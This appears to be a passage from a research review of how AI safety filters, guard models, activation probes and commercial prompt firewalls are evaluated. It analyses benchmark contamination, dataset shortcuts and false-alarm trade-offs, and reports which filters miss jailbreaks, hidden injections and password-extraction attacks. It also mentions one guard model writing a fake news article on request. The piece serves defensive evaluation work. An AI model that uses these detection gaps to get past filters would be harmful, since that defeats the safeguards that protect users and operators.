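Of the 1,300 published prompts, 500 are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A filter that passes everything would therefore score 38.5% on the published prompts and 6.9% on the new ones, a "generalization gap" of almost 32 points, even though it has memorized nothing. A filter that blocks everything would score almost 32 points higher on the new prompts than on the published ones.

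The paper's totals allow a comparison on harmful prompts alone. Qwen3Guard caught 767 of the 935 harmful prompts (82.0%). It classified 49 new prompts correctly, of which at most 10 were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 new harmful prompts. It therefore caught between 718 and 728 of the 800 published ones. The table shows the same calculation for the nine models with separate scores on new prompts.

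| Model | All prompts, published → new | Harmful caught, published | Harmful caught, new | Harmless passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% | 91% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% | 92% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% | 88% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% → 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% | 94% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% → 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% | 90% |
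| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% → 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% | 64% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% → 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% | 96% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% | 66% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% | 97% |

Qwen3Guard's drop remains after the correction and is far too large to be due to chance. WildGuard and the larger Granite Guardian also did much worse on the new harmful prompts. But Llama Guard 3 8B's reported 26-point drop disappears. It caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, and its accuracy fell only because the new set had so few harmless prompts for it to pass.

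The table also undermines Young's advice on which model to choose. The two models with the smallest reported gaps failed to pass about a third of ordinary, harmless messages. Granite Guardian 3.3 8B caught nearly as many of the new harmful prompts as they did and passed 88% of the harmless ones.

The rows of the paper's dataset table add up to 1,545 prompts, but the stated total is 1,445. The rows include 610 harmless prompts, while the total counts only 510. The accuracy figures are consistent with 1,445 prompts. The total probably leaves out the 100 harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, since the paper's breakdown of errors includes only 100 prompts from that collection, all of them harmful.

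If so, the results leave out harmless prompts that each share a topic with a harmful one, which makes them the most likely to cause false alarms. *Qwen3Guard*, a documentation page for Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail software, reports an F1 of 0.760 on JailbreakBench, apparently for the smallest version of the model. If the test used all 200 prompts, the only counts that give this score are 100 harmful prompts caught and 63 harmless ones blocked. The 8B version may do better, but its 91% on published prompts would probably have been lower if the harmless prompts had been included.

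### Harder prompts and doubtful labels

Young also explains that the published harmful prompts state their purpose openly, while the new ones sound like plausible professional questions and require more understanding. The new prompts would therefore be harder even for a filter that had never seen either set.

The results for individual categories support this. Across all models, almost 97% of verdicts on the 28 business prompts were wrong. The paper's percentages are consistent with nine models, which would mean that 8 of 252 verdicts were correct. Llama Guard 3 1B gave seven of the correct verdicts, so the other eight models together caught only one prompt. Models that had done badly on the published jailbreaks also failed here, which contamination can't explain.

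Some of the filter decisions counted as failures may be reasonable. One of the paper's examples of an attack is a customer asking for a late refund because a grandmother has died. Another is a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, which Young calls borderline but still counts as a miss if the filter passes it. A shop may want its chatbot to refuse the refund, but the request isn't harmful content, and many companies would want the safety question answered. Young reports almost perfect agreement between annotators on the new prompts (a kappa of 0.89). This shows that the annotators applied the same standard, but the filters' developers may have had a different one in mind.

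*GuardNet* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from an even less suitable comparison. An injection detector from Protect AI had an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on JailbreakBench, which the paper treats as evidence of memorization. But a detector built only to find injections and jailbreaks should let all of JailbreakBench's plain requests through, so it would score 0.000 there even if it had memorized nothing.

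The drop can be small when the new prompts are closer in type to the original ones. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested methods on 412 jailbreaks that shared few word sequences with the methods' training data and used strategies absent from it. F1 fell by only 2 to 3 points. These methods read a language model's internal activity, so the result may not apply to Qwen3Guard, but it shows that unfamiliar jailbreaks don't always cause a large drop.

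### How to isolate contamination

In a better test, researchers would write a new version of each published prompt, harmful or harmless, keeping the request, the framing and the level of difficulty. People who didn't know which version was the original would check the labels. If a filter caught many more of the originals than of the new versions, neither the share of harmful items nor a change of subject could explain the difference.

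The rewriting might still make prompts slightly harder. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, deal with this by adding a control set of items that have never been public. They write a first version and two rewrites of each control item, just as for the published items. Any gap between first versions and rewrites in the control set must come from the writing, since no model has seen either. The estimate is then

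effect of exposure = gap on published items − gap on control items.

Suppose a filter catches 90% of the published prompts and 75% of their rewrites, while in the control set it catches 80% of the prompts and 76% of the rewrites. The drops are 15 and 4 points, so about 11 points of the first drop would be due to exposure. Rewriting may affect the two sets differently, so Opoku and Banahene also widen the margin of error to allow for this.

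Even comparing original questions with paraphrases can miss most of the contamination. Researchers deliberately trained four language models on some questions from an arithmetic benchmark. The models' accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on the leaked wording, but also by 19 points on paraphrases that were not in the training data. The comparison would therefore detect only the 6-point difference and miss about three-quarters of the effect, with a wide margin of error that runs from half of the effect to all of it. The experiment used arithmetic questions, not safety verdicts, but the same could easily happen with a filter that has learned which requests are on the list.

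Newly written requests of the same type and difficulty would help reveal the hidden part, because the filter can't have learned their content. Opoku and Banahene cite GSM1k, a set of new arithmetic problems matched to an older benchmark. Some families of models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on the older benchmark, and others scored about the same. Young's new prompts would have served this purpose if they had been matched to the published ones. However, matching difficulty is hard when the requests differ.

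The test also has to be large. With 200 items per benchmark, the rule that Opoku and Banahene had set in advance detected an artificial ten-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of trials. Researchers need to count changes in both directions, because *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models often fail on the original wording of a question and succeed on a paraphrase, which memorization of the original can't explain. Another approach, keeping test items private, prevents future contamination but can't measure past contamination.

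### Seven ways to ask for a verdict

A guard model receives instructions along with the text it classifies, and changing those instructions can change the classification. Young tested five of the models with seven instruction formats. Six imitated the instructions that go with particular filters, and the seventh was a minimal generic request.

| Model | Own format | Lowest of seven | Highest of seven |
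|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.1% | 81.1% | 82.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.2% | 59.1% | 62.4% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 60.4% | 54.3% | 61.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.2% | 48.6% | 69.3% |

ShieldGemma's score changed by more than 20 points, enough to change its place in a ranking, but the paper doesn't report whether it caught more harmful prompts or just blocked more prompts of every kind. A filter that blocks every prompt would score 64.7% on this test, higher than seven of the ten models scored in the main experiment.

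Young takes Qwen3Guard's stability as a sign that it understands harm rather than matching patterns, and suggests that stability across formats may indicate how well a filter handles new attacks. The study's results contradict this, since Qwen3Guard had the most stable score but also the largest drop on new prompts.

The stability may have a simpler explanation. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation, Qwen3Guard's built-in template already contains the instruction to classify the text. If Young's software used that template, the model received its usual instructions every time, with the other format added as extra text. The paper doesn't describe this step in enough detail to show whether it did.

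General-purpose models acting as filters can be even more sensitive. *Safety-Flag* (2026) asked several of them to choose between two lettered answers, "flag" and "do not flag". Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 97% of XSTest's safe prompts with the original instructions, 49% when the researchers reworded the policy, and 33% when they only swapped the two letters. Rewording the policy hardly affected Qwen2.5-7B.

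### Replies that are not verdicts

The software that reads a guard model's reply also affects the score. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B caught 49.9% of the harmful prompts and let 12.5% through. The other 38% of its replies were evidently not a clear "block" or "allow", and Young counted them as errors. If a company also blocked every prompt that got an unreadable reply, the model would stop 87.5% of harmful prompts, more than Qwen3Guard, but also about 34% of harmless ones. Its small gap between published and new prompts is therefore weak evidence that it classifies prompts well.

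In some of these replies, the model answered the user. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B did this 11.1% of the time and Nemotron 13.6%, by Young's automated count. In one case, Granite wrote a fake news article for someone who claimed to be studying disinformation. Young calls this a new kind of jailbreak that turns a filter into a source of harm. That would be true if an application showed users the filter's output, but most applications need only the verdict.

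The instructions may have caused part of the problem. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) explain in *Granite Guardian* that IBM trained its models on a fixed template containing the marked-off text, a definition of the risk and an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No". A model given a prompt in another format may fall back on its earlier training as a chatbot.

Qwen3Guard creates a different difficulty because it has a third verdict, "controversial", for content that some companies would block and others allow. In Alibaba's tests, treating these verdicts as "unsafe" gave the 8B model an F1 of 0.91 on one benchmark and 0.69 on another. Treating them as "safe" changed the scores to 0.76 and 0.81. Young doesn't say how the study counted these verdicts. Requests with a plausible professional reason are the most likely to get this verdict, so if Young's software counted it as "safe", some of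 Qwen3Guard's misses on the new prompts were requests it had marked "controversial".

### Why Llama Guard scored so low

Llama Guard 3 8B caught 21.8% of the harmful prompts, and a community version of the original Llama Guard caught 4.5%. These rates are hard to reconcile with other tests. Alibaba, a competitor, reports that Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 of 0.995 on SimpleSafetyTests and 0.990 on the prompts from HarmBench. The first figure corresponds to one miss in 100, which Bassani and Sanchez also found.

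The choice of prompts and labels probably explains much of the difference. Three-quarters of Young's harmful prompts are published jailbreaks, and many of these are wrappers that may contain no specific harmful request. Llama Guard 3 checks text for 14 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime. Padhi and colleagues point out that Meta handles jailbreaks with a separate model, Prompt Guard. Under Llama Guard's policy, "safe" can be the right label for a wrapper with no harmful request, but Young counts it as a miss.

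The three most accurate models in the study had all learned about jailbreaks. Qwen3Guard has a category for them, and IBM generated its own for training. For *WildGuard* (2024), Rao, Han and colleagues extracted tactics from real conversations with chatbots and used them to write new training prompts. A filter trained this way can recognize a familiar style of jailbreak without having seen the test items, which is another possible reason for high scores on published prompts. (The next section looks at such shortcuts.)

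Other researchers have found that Llama Guard misses many jailbreaks, though fewer than in Young's test. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), the newer Llama Guard 4 detected 54% of a set of jailbreaks collected from real users, and OpenAI's moderation service detected 49%.

Unreadable replies can explain only a small part of the community version's poor result. It let 88.1% of harmful prompts through and caught 4.5%, so at most 7.4% of its replies were unclear. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) also reports that the 7B Llama Guard sometimes gave replies that the researchers couldn't code as safe or unsafe. A bug that recorded "unsafe" replies as "safe" would be harder to spot, and the published figures can't rule one out.

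The format of the instructions is a more likely cause. Young left Llama Guard 3 8B out of the seven-format test, but the 1B version's results look wrong too. It failed to pass 36% of harmless conversations, whereas Bassani and Sanchez found it blocked at most 3% of safe prompts, even when full of typos. *Llama Guard*, another of Mozilla.ai's documentation pages, reports a test with Meta's own template, apparently on the 1B version. The model blocked only 2.8% of XSTest's safe prompts. Its F1 on JailbreakBench was 0.891, which corresponds to catching 98 of 100 harmful prompts and blocking 22 of 100 harmless ones.

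Young also concludes from the Llama Guard results that smaller guard models may be better. The 1B version caught 36 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the 8B version, but it also let through 33 points fewer of the harmless ones. Most of its apparent advantage came from letting fewer prompts through, whether harmful or harmless.

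## Eighteen prompt collections and the leave-one-dataset-out test

A filter can score well on published prompts it has never seen by recognizing which collection they come from. Many collections contain only attacks or only harmless text, and the prompts within each tend to look alike. Every AdvBench request, for instance, is a harmful command. A classifier trained on half of AdvBench could learn to label anything in that style malicious, and so get the other half right without learning anything about harm. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut because it gives the right answer on the test for a reason that may not hold elsewhere.

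Medical AI had this problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when several systems appeared to detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that the systems relied on incidental features of the images rather than signs of disease, and failed in new hospitals. The cause was how the developers had gathered their training images.

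In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) looked for the same problem in detectors of malicious prompts. Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. The study first appeared in February 2026, and a later revision changed one of its main conclusions.

### The collections and the probes

Fomin combined 18 public collections into a set of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and injections hidden in emails, code, tables and tool outputs. For most tests, Fomin merged one tiny collection into a similar one, which left 17. Six of these contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. The other six contain both, though two of them are more than 90% attacks.

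Some of the formats are easy to recognize. Each of the roughly 10,000 prompts in Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, comes with the same instruction telling the chatbot to keep the password secret. All the attacks in LLMail are emails with a subject line and a body. The largest source of harmless emails is the archive of the energy company Enron.

The classifiers were probes of a language model's internal activity. Fomin fed each prompt to Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the last layer's activity at the end of the user's message as a list of 4,096 numbers. The main probe used logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Fomin chose simple methods like this so that differences in the results would come from how the classifiers were tested.

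### Two ways to test the same classifier

The usual test is cross-validation. Suppose a researcher has four collections of 100 prompts each. Two consist of emails, one of attacks and the other of harmless office messages, with slightly different headers. The other two consist of single sentences, one of harmful commands and the other of harmless questions. Five-fold cross-validation then works as follows:

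1. The researcher shuffles all 400 prompts and deals them into five groups of 80, so that each group has about 20 prompts from every collection.
2. The classifier trains on four of the groups and gives verdicts on the fifth.
3. The researcher repeats this with a new classifier for each of the other groups.

A classifier that has learned only the four formats classifies every prompt correctly, because it has trained on about 80 prompts in each format.

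The leave-one-dataset-out test uses the same prompts but divides them by collection:

1. The researcher removes one whole collection.
2. The classifier trains on the other three and gives verdicts on the one it has never seen.
3. The researcher puts the collection back, removes another, and continues until each has had its turn.

When the attack emails are left out of the training data, the only emails in it are harmless, so a classifier that goes by format lets all 100 attacks through. When the harmless office emails are left out, the only emails in it are attacks, so the classifier blocks all 100 office emails. The same happens with the single sentences. Its accuracy falls from 100% to zero, whereas a classifier that judged meaning would do about equally well in both tests.

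The probe blocked 0.8% of the Enron emails in the test when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4% when Fomin left Enron out of the training data.

### How far the scores fell

The probe had an AUC of 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when whole collections were left out of training. It therefore ranked a random harmless prompt above a random attack 4 times in 1,000 in the first test and 88 times in 1,000 in the second. Six of the collections come with official test sets, but these did not show the drop. The probe's AUC on them was 0.997 because their prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts.

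The size of the drop depended heavily on the collection. The table shows the probe's accuracy on the six collections with official test sets.

| Collection | Share of attacks | Other prompts from it in training | Whole collection left out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 points |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 points |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 points |
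| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 points |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 points |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 points |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each collection, and Deepset's test set has only 116 prompts, so its gap could easily be due to chance. The gaps of 16 points or more are far too large to be due to chance. Two of the four largest gaps are in collections that contain both attacks and harmless prompts, so single-class collections can't fully explain the gaps.

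In the revised version, Fomin repeated the test with probes on three other language models.

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, collection left out | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

(The AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, not 16.5.) The four probes looked equally good in cross-validation but differed clearly on unfamiliar collections. They also failed on different collections. With InjecAgent left out, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of its attacks and the smaller Qwen probe caught none. Even on Llama, reading the activity four tokens later cut the share of LLMail attacks caught from 71% to 29%. A good result on one left-out collection is therefore weak evidence that a probe will do well on another.

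### Whether the pooled AUC exaggerates the drop

A collection of only attacks has no AUC of its own because it has no harmless prompts to rank them against, so Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 runs into one ranking. But each run trained a new probe, and a score of 0.6 from one probe may be equivalent to 0.4 from another. Pooling can therefore lower the AUC even if every probe ranks its own prompts well.

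*Latent Undertow*, which Fomin co-wrote, repeated the test with 29 collections, seven of which contained both kinds of prompt. On those seven, a linear probe like the one in the original study had an average AUC of 0.814 within collections and 0.796 when the researchers pooled the scores. Pooling lowered the AUC of a more complex probe much more, from 0.918 to 0.810. The drop to 0.912 was measured with a linear probe, so pooling probably explains only a small part of it.

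Leaving out a single-class collection also changes the balance of the training data. Without Mosscap, attacks make up about 41% of it, and without the harmless collection Dolly they make up about 52%. A classifier trained on fewer attacks tends to give lower scores, which here would go to the attacks that were left out. This effect can be strong when researchers leave out one item at a time. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) report that logistic regression averaged an AUC of 0.23 on random data, where it should be 0.5. However, their data sets were small, and Fomin's probes gave attacks and harmless prompts equal total weight in training, which should remove most of the bias.

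David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, instead ranked the attacks from each collection against one shared pool of harmless prompts, so that even an all-attack collection gets an AUC. The Llama probe's AUC averaged 0.90 over nine collections, close to the original result. But at a threshold that blocked 1% of harmless prompts, the probe caught 78% of the attacks in AdvBench and only 5% of those in Mosscap, even though its AUC on Mosscap was 0.83. For a company that can't tolerate many false alarms, the loss on unfamiliar attacks may be much worse than the AUC suggests.

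### Unfamiliar style, unfamiliar attacks or unfamiliar labels

The probe may do worse on a left-out collection because it relied on style, or because that collection contains a kind of attack missing from the collections it was trained on. A drop alone doesn't prove the first explanation.

The probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench's requests when AdvBench was left out of its training data, but only 42.8% of HarmBench's 400 requests when HarmBench was left out. A quarter of HarmBench's requests are for copyrighted text. A probe trained on few or no such requests labeled as malicious will probably miss them, even if it depends little on style.

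Fomin also left whole kinds of attack out of the training data. Leaving out both AdvBench and HarmBench instead of one lowered accuracy on their plain harmful requests from 71% to 45%, so training on one evidently helped the probe with the other. For jailbreaks, leaving out both collections instead of one lowered accuracy by only 1 point, and for hidden injections, leaving out all three lowered it by less than 1 point. The jailbreak collections seem to have had little in common that the probe could use, and so do the injection collections. This could be because their styles differ, or because "jailbreak" and "injection" each cover attacks that work in different ways.

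The collections may also disagree about what counts as an attack. Jayavibhav had the largest gap in the table, but in the later study by David and Fomin, Jayavibhav's attacks were easy to distinguish from the shared pool of harmless prompts, with AUCs between 0.93 and 0.95 on three models. That suggests the difficulty lies mostly in Jayavibhav's own harmless prompts. They may look unusually like attacks, or their labelers may have used a looser standard for "harmless".

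An experiment that changed the wording and kept the meaning provides the best evidence that style matters. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one malicious collection and one harmless one. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from those collections but did far worse on unfamiliar ones. One Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 42% of AdvBench and 29% of HarmBench, and one Llama-3.1-70B probe caught less than 1% of each. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases were usually more than 95% accurate on the familiar collections, which shows that testing on those collections requires little understanding.

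The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious request with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless requests as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless sentences from AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes passed between 83% and 100%. The sentences were harmless before and after the paraphrase, so the probes must have been reacting to the phrasing. Wang, Wei and colleagues also found that the probes blocked 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words. Probes trained on a single pair of collections are especially likely to learn shortcuts, so Fomin's probes, which trained on 16, probably depended less on phrasing.

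### Features that depend on one collection

Fomin also looked for shortcuts inside the classifier. The 4,096 numbers that the main probe uses are hard to interpret one at a time, so for this search Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts the model's activity into a much longer list of features. This one has 131,072 features, of which only about 47 are active at once. Researchers can often work out what a feature responds to, such as role-play or garbled characters, by looking at the texts that activate it most.

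A classifier trained on these features to identify which collection a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A safety classifier could therefore easily use a prompt's collection as a shortcut for judging whether it is harmful, but this result doesn't show that it does.

To find out which features the safety classifier was using in this way, Fomin introduced a measure called retention. Let *w* be the weight of a feature when the classifier trains on all *k* collections, and *w*₋ᵢ its weight when collection *i* is missing. Then

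retention = the smallest of *w*₋₁ ÷ *w*, *w*₋₂ ÷ *w*, …, *w*₋ₖ ÷ *w*.

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 when all collections are included, and weights of 1.9, 2.1 and 0.4 when each of three collections is left out in turn. The ratios are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.2, so its retention is 0.2, and most of its weight came from the third collection. A retention near 1 means no single collection matters much. A negative retention means the feature switched between counting towards "malicious" and counting towards "harmless" when a collection was left out.

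Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama and 22 (44%) on Gemma. Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active about as often on harmless prompts as on attacks, so they mainly helped to identify which collection a prompt came from. The other six were much more active on attacks and would have looked like good evidence of malice in an ordinary check. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav collection was left out.

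The percentages depend on the cutoff Fomin chose. On Llama, a cutoff of 0.3 gives 14% and a cutoff of 0.7 gives 56%. Because Fomin takes the smallest ratio, each additional collection also gives a feature another chance to fall below the cutoff. Low retention is ambiguous in the same way as low accuracy on a left-out collection. If only Mosscap contained attempts to extract a password, a feature that correctly recognized such attempts would lose its weight without Mosscap and be counted as a shortcut.

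The idea that these features explain the gap has a more serious problem. When Fomin removed all 14 from the Llama classifier, its average AUC on left-out collections with both kinds of prompt barely changed, going from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried the same information. The original abstract offered the shortcuts as a way to understand why classifiers fail on new data, but in the revision Fomin no longer claims that they cause the gap.

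### Remedies that did not work

Fomin tried seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on the source of their data. The change in overall accuracy on left-out collections ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7.

Four of the methods changed how much each prompt counted in training so that large collections or common kinds of attack wouldn't dominate. They made no difference or lowered accuracy by up to a point. Another method trained the classifier against an adversary that predicted which collection each prompt came from, so that the classifier would learn to ignore anything that revealed the collection. This raised accuracy by 0.4 points, but the results for individual collections varied widely between runs. Deleting the 22 shortcut features on Gemma gave the largest gain, 0.7 points.

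The worst result came when Fomin removed the 16 directions in Llama's activity that best identified the collections. Accuracy fell by 1.75 points overall, while removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Accuracy rose by 21 points on LLMail but fell by 34 on InjecAgent. About 9% of the safety classifier's weight lay in the 16 directions, compared with 0.4% expected by chance. Some of what identifies a collection therefore also helps to identify attacks, and removing it makes attacks harder to detect. This makes sense for InjecAgent, where every attack arrives in the result of a tool, which is both part of the collection's format and part of what makes the text an attack.

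David and Fomin later got better results by adding a short instruction after the user's message. The instruction asked the language model to classify the input as malicious or benign, and they read the model's activity at the end of it. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the Llama probe caught 51% of unfamiliar attacks on average, up from 31%. The Gemma probe gained 24 percentage points, but the Qwen probe gained fewer than 5. The researchers warn that measurements at such a strict threshold are noisy.

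Removing shortcuts from the data may be easier than removing them from the classifier. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) presents a training set in which harmless and malicious instructions each appear both inside and outside a quoted block of text, so their position does not predict the label.

### Comparison with Meta's filters

Fomin also compared the Llama probe with Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 8B. Zenity has an interest in the result. In a blog post about the study, *Looking Inside*, Zenity Labs advises buyers of security products to ask whether a product monitors the language model's internal state, as the probe does. However, the study's main finding is unflattering to Fomin's own probe, the code is public, and Zenity Labs concedes in the post that the probe raises too many false alarms to work alone.

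The probe blocked 6.8% of harmless prompts at its default threshold, compared with 0.4% for Prompt Guard 2 and 3.0% for Llama Guard, so comparing attacks caught at default settings favors the probe. Nearly two-thirds of its false alarms came from the Enron emails. The revision also gives results with the probe's threshold raised until it blocked as few harmless prompts as each filter. The table shows the share of attacks caught.

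| Kind of attack | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe, same false alarms (0.4%) | Llama Guard 3 8B | Probe, same false alarms (3.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 37% | 46% | 97% | 64% |
| Jailbreaks | 49% | 20% | 29% | 56% |
| Hidden injections | 37% | 21% | 27% | 60% |
| Password extraction | 100% | 12% | 15% | 54% |

Prompt Guard 2 beat the probe on everything except plain harmful requests, which Meta did not build it to catch. The study's abstract describes the filters as failing on hidden injections because they detect at most 37%, but the probe catches only 21% at an equally low false-alarm rate. The probe did better than Llama Guard on all the attacks that involve a trick and much worse on harmful requests, as one would expect from Llama Guard's training. Fomin left attacks through tools out of this comparison because neither filter can read tool descriptions.

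Prompt Guard 2 caught 100% of the password-extraction prompts, but so did two other injection detectors, from Protect AI and Deepset, even though Protect AI's caught only 8% of the hidden injections. All the password prompts contain the same instruction to guard a secret, and the text that Fomin gave the filters included it. A filter that reacts to this instruction would block every prompt in the collection, whatever the user's message said. The collection has no harmless messages sent under the same instruction, so these scores don't show whether the filters detected the attacks.

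The comparison isn't entirely equal, because Fomin made sure that the probe had never trained on the collection it was tested on, while Meta's filters may have trained on some of the collections. For the same reason, the drop from 0.996 to 0.912 can't be used to estimate how much a commercial filter's score would fall on new data. Measuring that would require retraining the filter once for each collection, with that collection left out. This takes minutes for a simple probe but could be very expensive for a large guard model, and only the vendor can retrain a closed product.

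## Outside comparisons of commercial firewalls

Anyone with access to a closed product can test it, though only the vendor can retrain it. Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, tried to test the whole market. By the summer of 2024 they had found 13 products that filter a language model's inputs and outputs, nine closed and four open source. They tested all four open products but only three closed ones: Lakera Guard, Calypso AI Moderator and Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield. (One passage in the paper says they tested four closed products, but the results cover three.) Five of the nine closed products had no free trial, and most of the owners did not respond to requests for access.

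### The Palit benchmark

Palit and Woods built 500 prompts, 379 of them malicious, around four imaginary applications: a French translator, a personal finance assistant, a tool that turns questions into database queries, and a general chatbot. Judging by the published percentages, they wrote 81 of the malicious prompts by hand and generated the other 298 with three attack programs. One program tailors injections to an application's instructions, another tries known jailbreaks and encodings, and the third includes misspelled and indirect injections. Thirty of the 121 harmless prompts imitated attack techniques.

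Palit and Woods tested each product on the prompts alone and then with the application's instructions in front of them. As a baseline, they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older general-purpose model, whether each prompt was malicious.

| Product | Attacks caught, prompt alone | False alarms | Attacks caught, with instructions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (baseline) | 94% | 44% | 99% | 86% |
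| Rebuff (open) | 84% | 68% | timed out | timed out |
| LLM Guard (open) | 60% | 12% | 56% | 36% |
| Vigil (open) | 52% | 9% | 42% | 4% |
| Lakera Guard (closed) | 50% | 6% | 71% | 14% |
| Azure Prompt Shield (closed) | 36% | 7% | 48% | 7% |
| Calypso AI Moderator (closed) | 30% | 8% | 32% | 10% |
| LangKit, similarity scanner (open) | 22% | 10% | 45% | 15% |
| LangKit, canary scanner (open) | 13% | 0% | 14% | 0% |

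Palit and Woods named Lakera Guard and LLM Guard the best overall. Lakera Guard was also fast, taking less than a tenth of a second per prompt when it wasn't given the application's instructions, while Rebuff took 29 seconds. But LLM Guard blocked more than a third of the harmless prompts when it was given those instructions, a rate few companies would accept.

The study also reports accuracy and F1, but both are misleading because three-quarters of the prompts are attacks. A filter that blocks everything would have an accuracy of 75.8% and an F1 of 0.86, better than any of the seven products in either version of the test. Palit and Woods recognize the problem and reject the baseline model for its false alarms, despite its high accuracy.

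They also argue that companies need separate security products because GPT-3.5, when given the instructions, let every handwritten attack through. That can't be right if the model caught 99% of all attacks, since about a fifth of them were handwritten. The overall figures match the reported accuracy, so the error is probably in the breakdown by source.

For the other products, the breakdown matches the overall figures more closely, though not exactly. Based on this breakdown, the mix of attacks appears to have had a large effect on the ranking. With the instructions included, LLM Guard missed 5% of the handwritten attacks and 56% of the tailored injections, while Lakera missed 32% and 11%. A test with more handwritten attacks could have put LLM Guard ahead on attacks caught.

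### Missing products

Palit and Woods tested seven of the 13 products. The missing six don't change the order of those seven, but one of them could be better than the top-ranked product. If a vendor's willingness to take part were unrelated to quality, the chance that the seven included the best of the 13 would be 7 in 13, or 54%.

A vendor's willingness to take part may well depend on the quality of its product, though. A vendor that expects a poor result has a reason to decline. If some declined for that reason, the closed products in the test are better than the average closed product. Open products can be tested without the vendor's agreement, because anyone can download them, so a comparison between the two groups would make closed products look better than they are. But a firm that sells only to large companies may have no trial accounts to offer, and may ignore a request from two academics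 however good its product is. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

Access was still a problem in 2026. For *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 filters and general-purpose models from 17 developers, but could not access two commercial products. Some others were available only through free accounts that allowed fewer prompts than one run of the test required. The filters that large AI companies run around their own models are even harder to study because outsiders usually can't test them separately from the models.

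### One threshold per product

Palit and Woods report one pair of error rates per product. This is a fair test of how each product performs at its default settings, but it is often not enough to show which product is better at telling attacks from harmless prompts.

On prompts without the instructions, LLM Guard caught 10 percentage points more of the attacks than Lakera but also blocked 7 points more of the harmless prompts. Either product might be ahead if both had the same false-alarm rate, which is how the study in the next section compares filters. The study discussed here lists five of the seven products, including these two, as customizable.

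Lakera caught 50% of attacks and Azure Prompt Shield caught 36% on the same prompts, a difference too large to be chance. Lakera also raised slightly fewer false alarms, though the difference was only about one prompt out of 121. Raising Azure's threshold to match Lakera's false-alarm rate could not have helped it catch more attacks, so Lakera did better at that rate.

### Simple classifiers as a baseline

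An earlier comparison from IBM, *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024), had better baselines. The 2024 workshop version reported on 18 defenses, and the full 2025 paper covers 15. The defenses include commercial services from Microsoft and OpenAI, open injection detectors, guard models, and methods that ask a language model to check the prompt.

Zizzo and colleagues also trained four simple classifiers. One is a random forest, which classifies a prompt only by which words it contains. The other three, BERT, DeBERTa and GPT-2, are small language models from 2021 or earlier. The researchers trained the classifiers on part of a group of public collections, then tested them on the rest of that group and on collections absent from training. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

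| Defense | Attacks caught, training collections | False alarms | Attacks caught, other collections | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 62% | 0.1% | 40% | under 0.1% |
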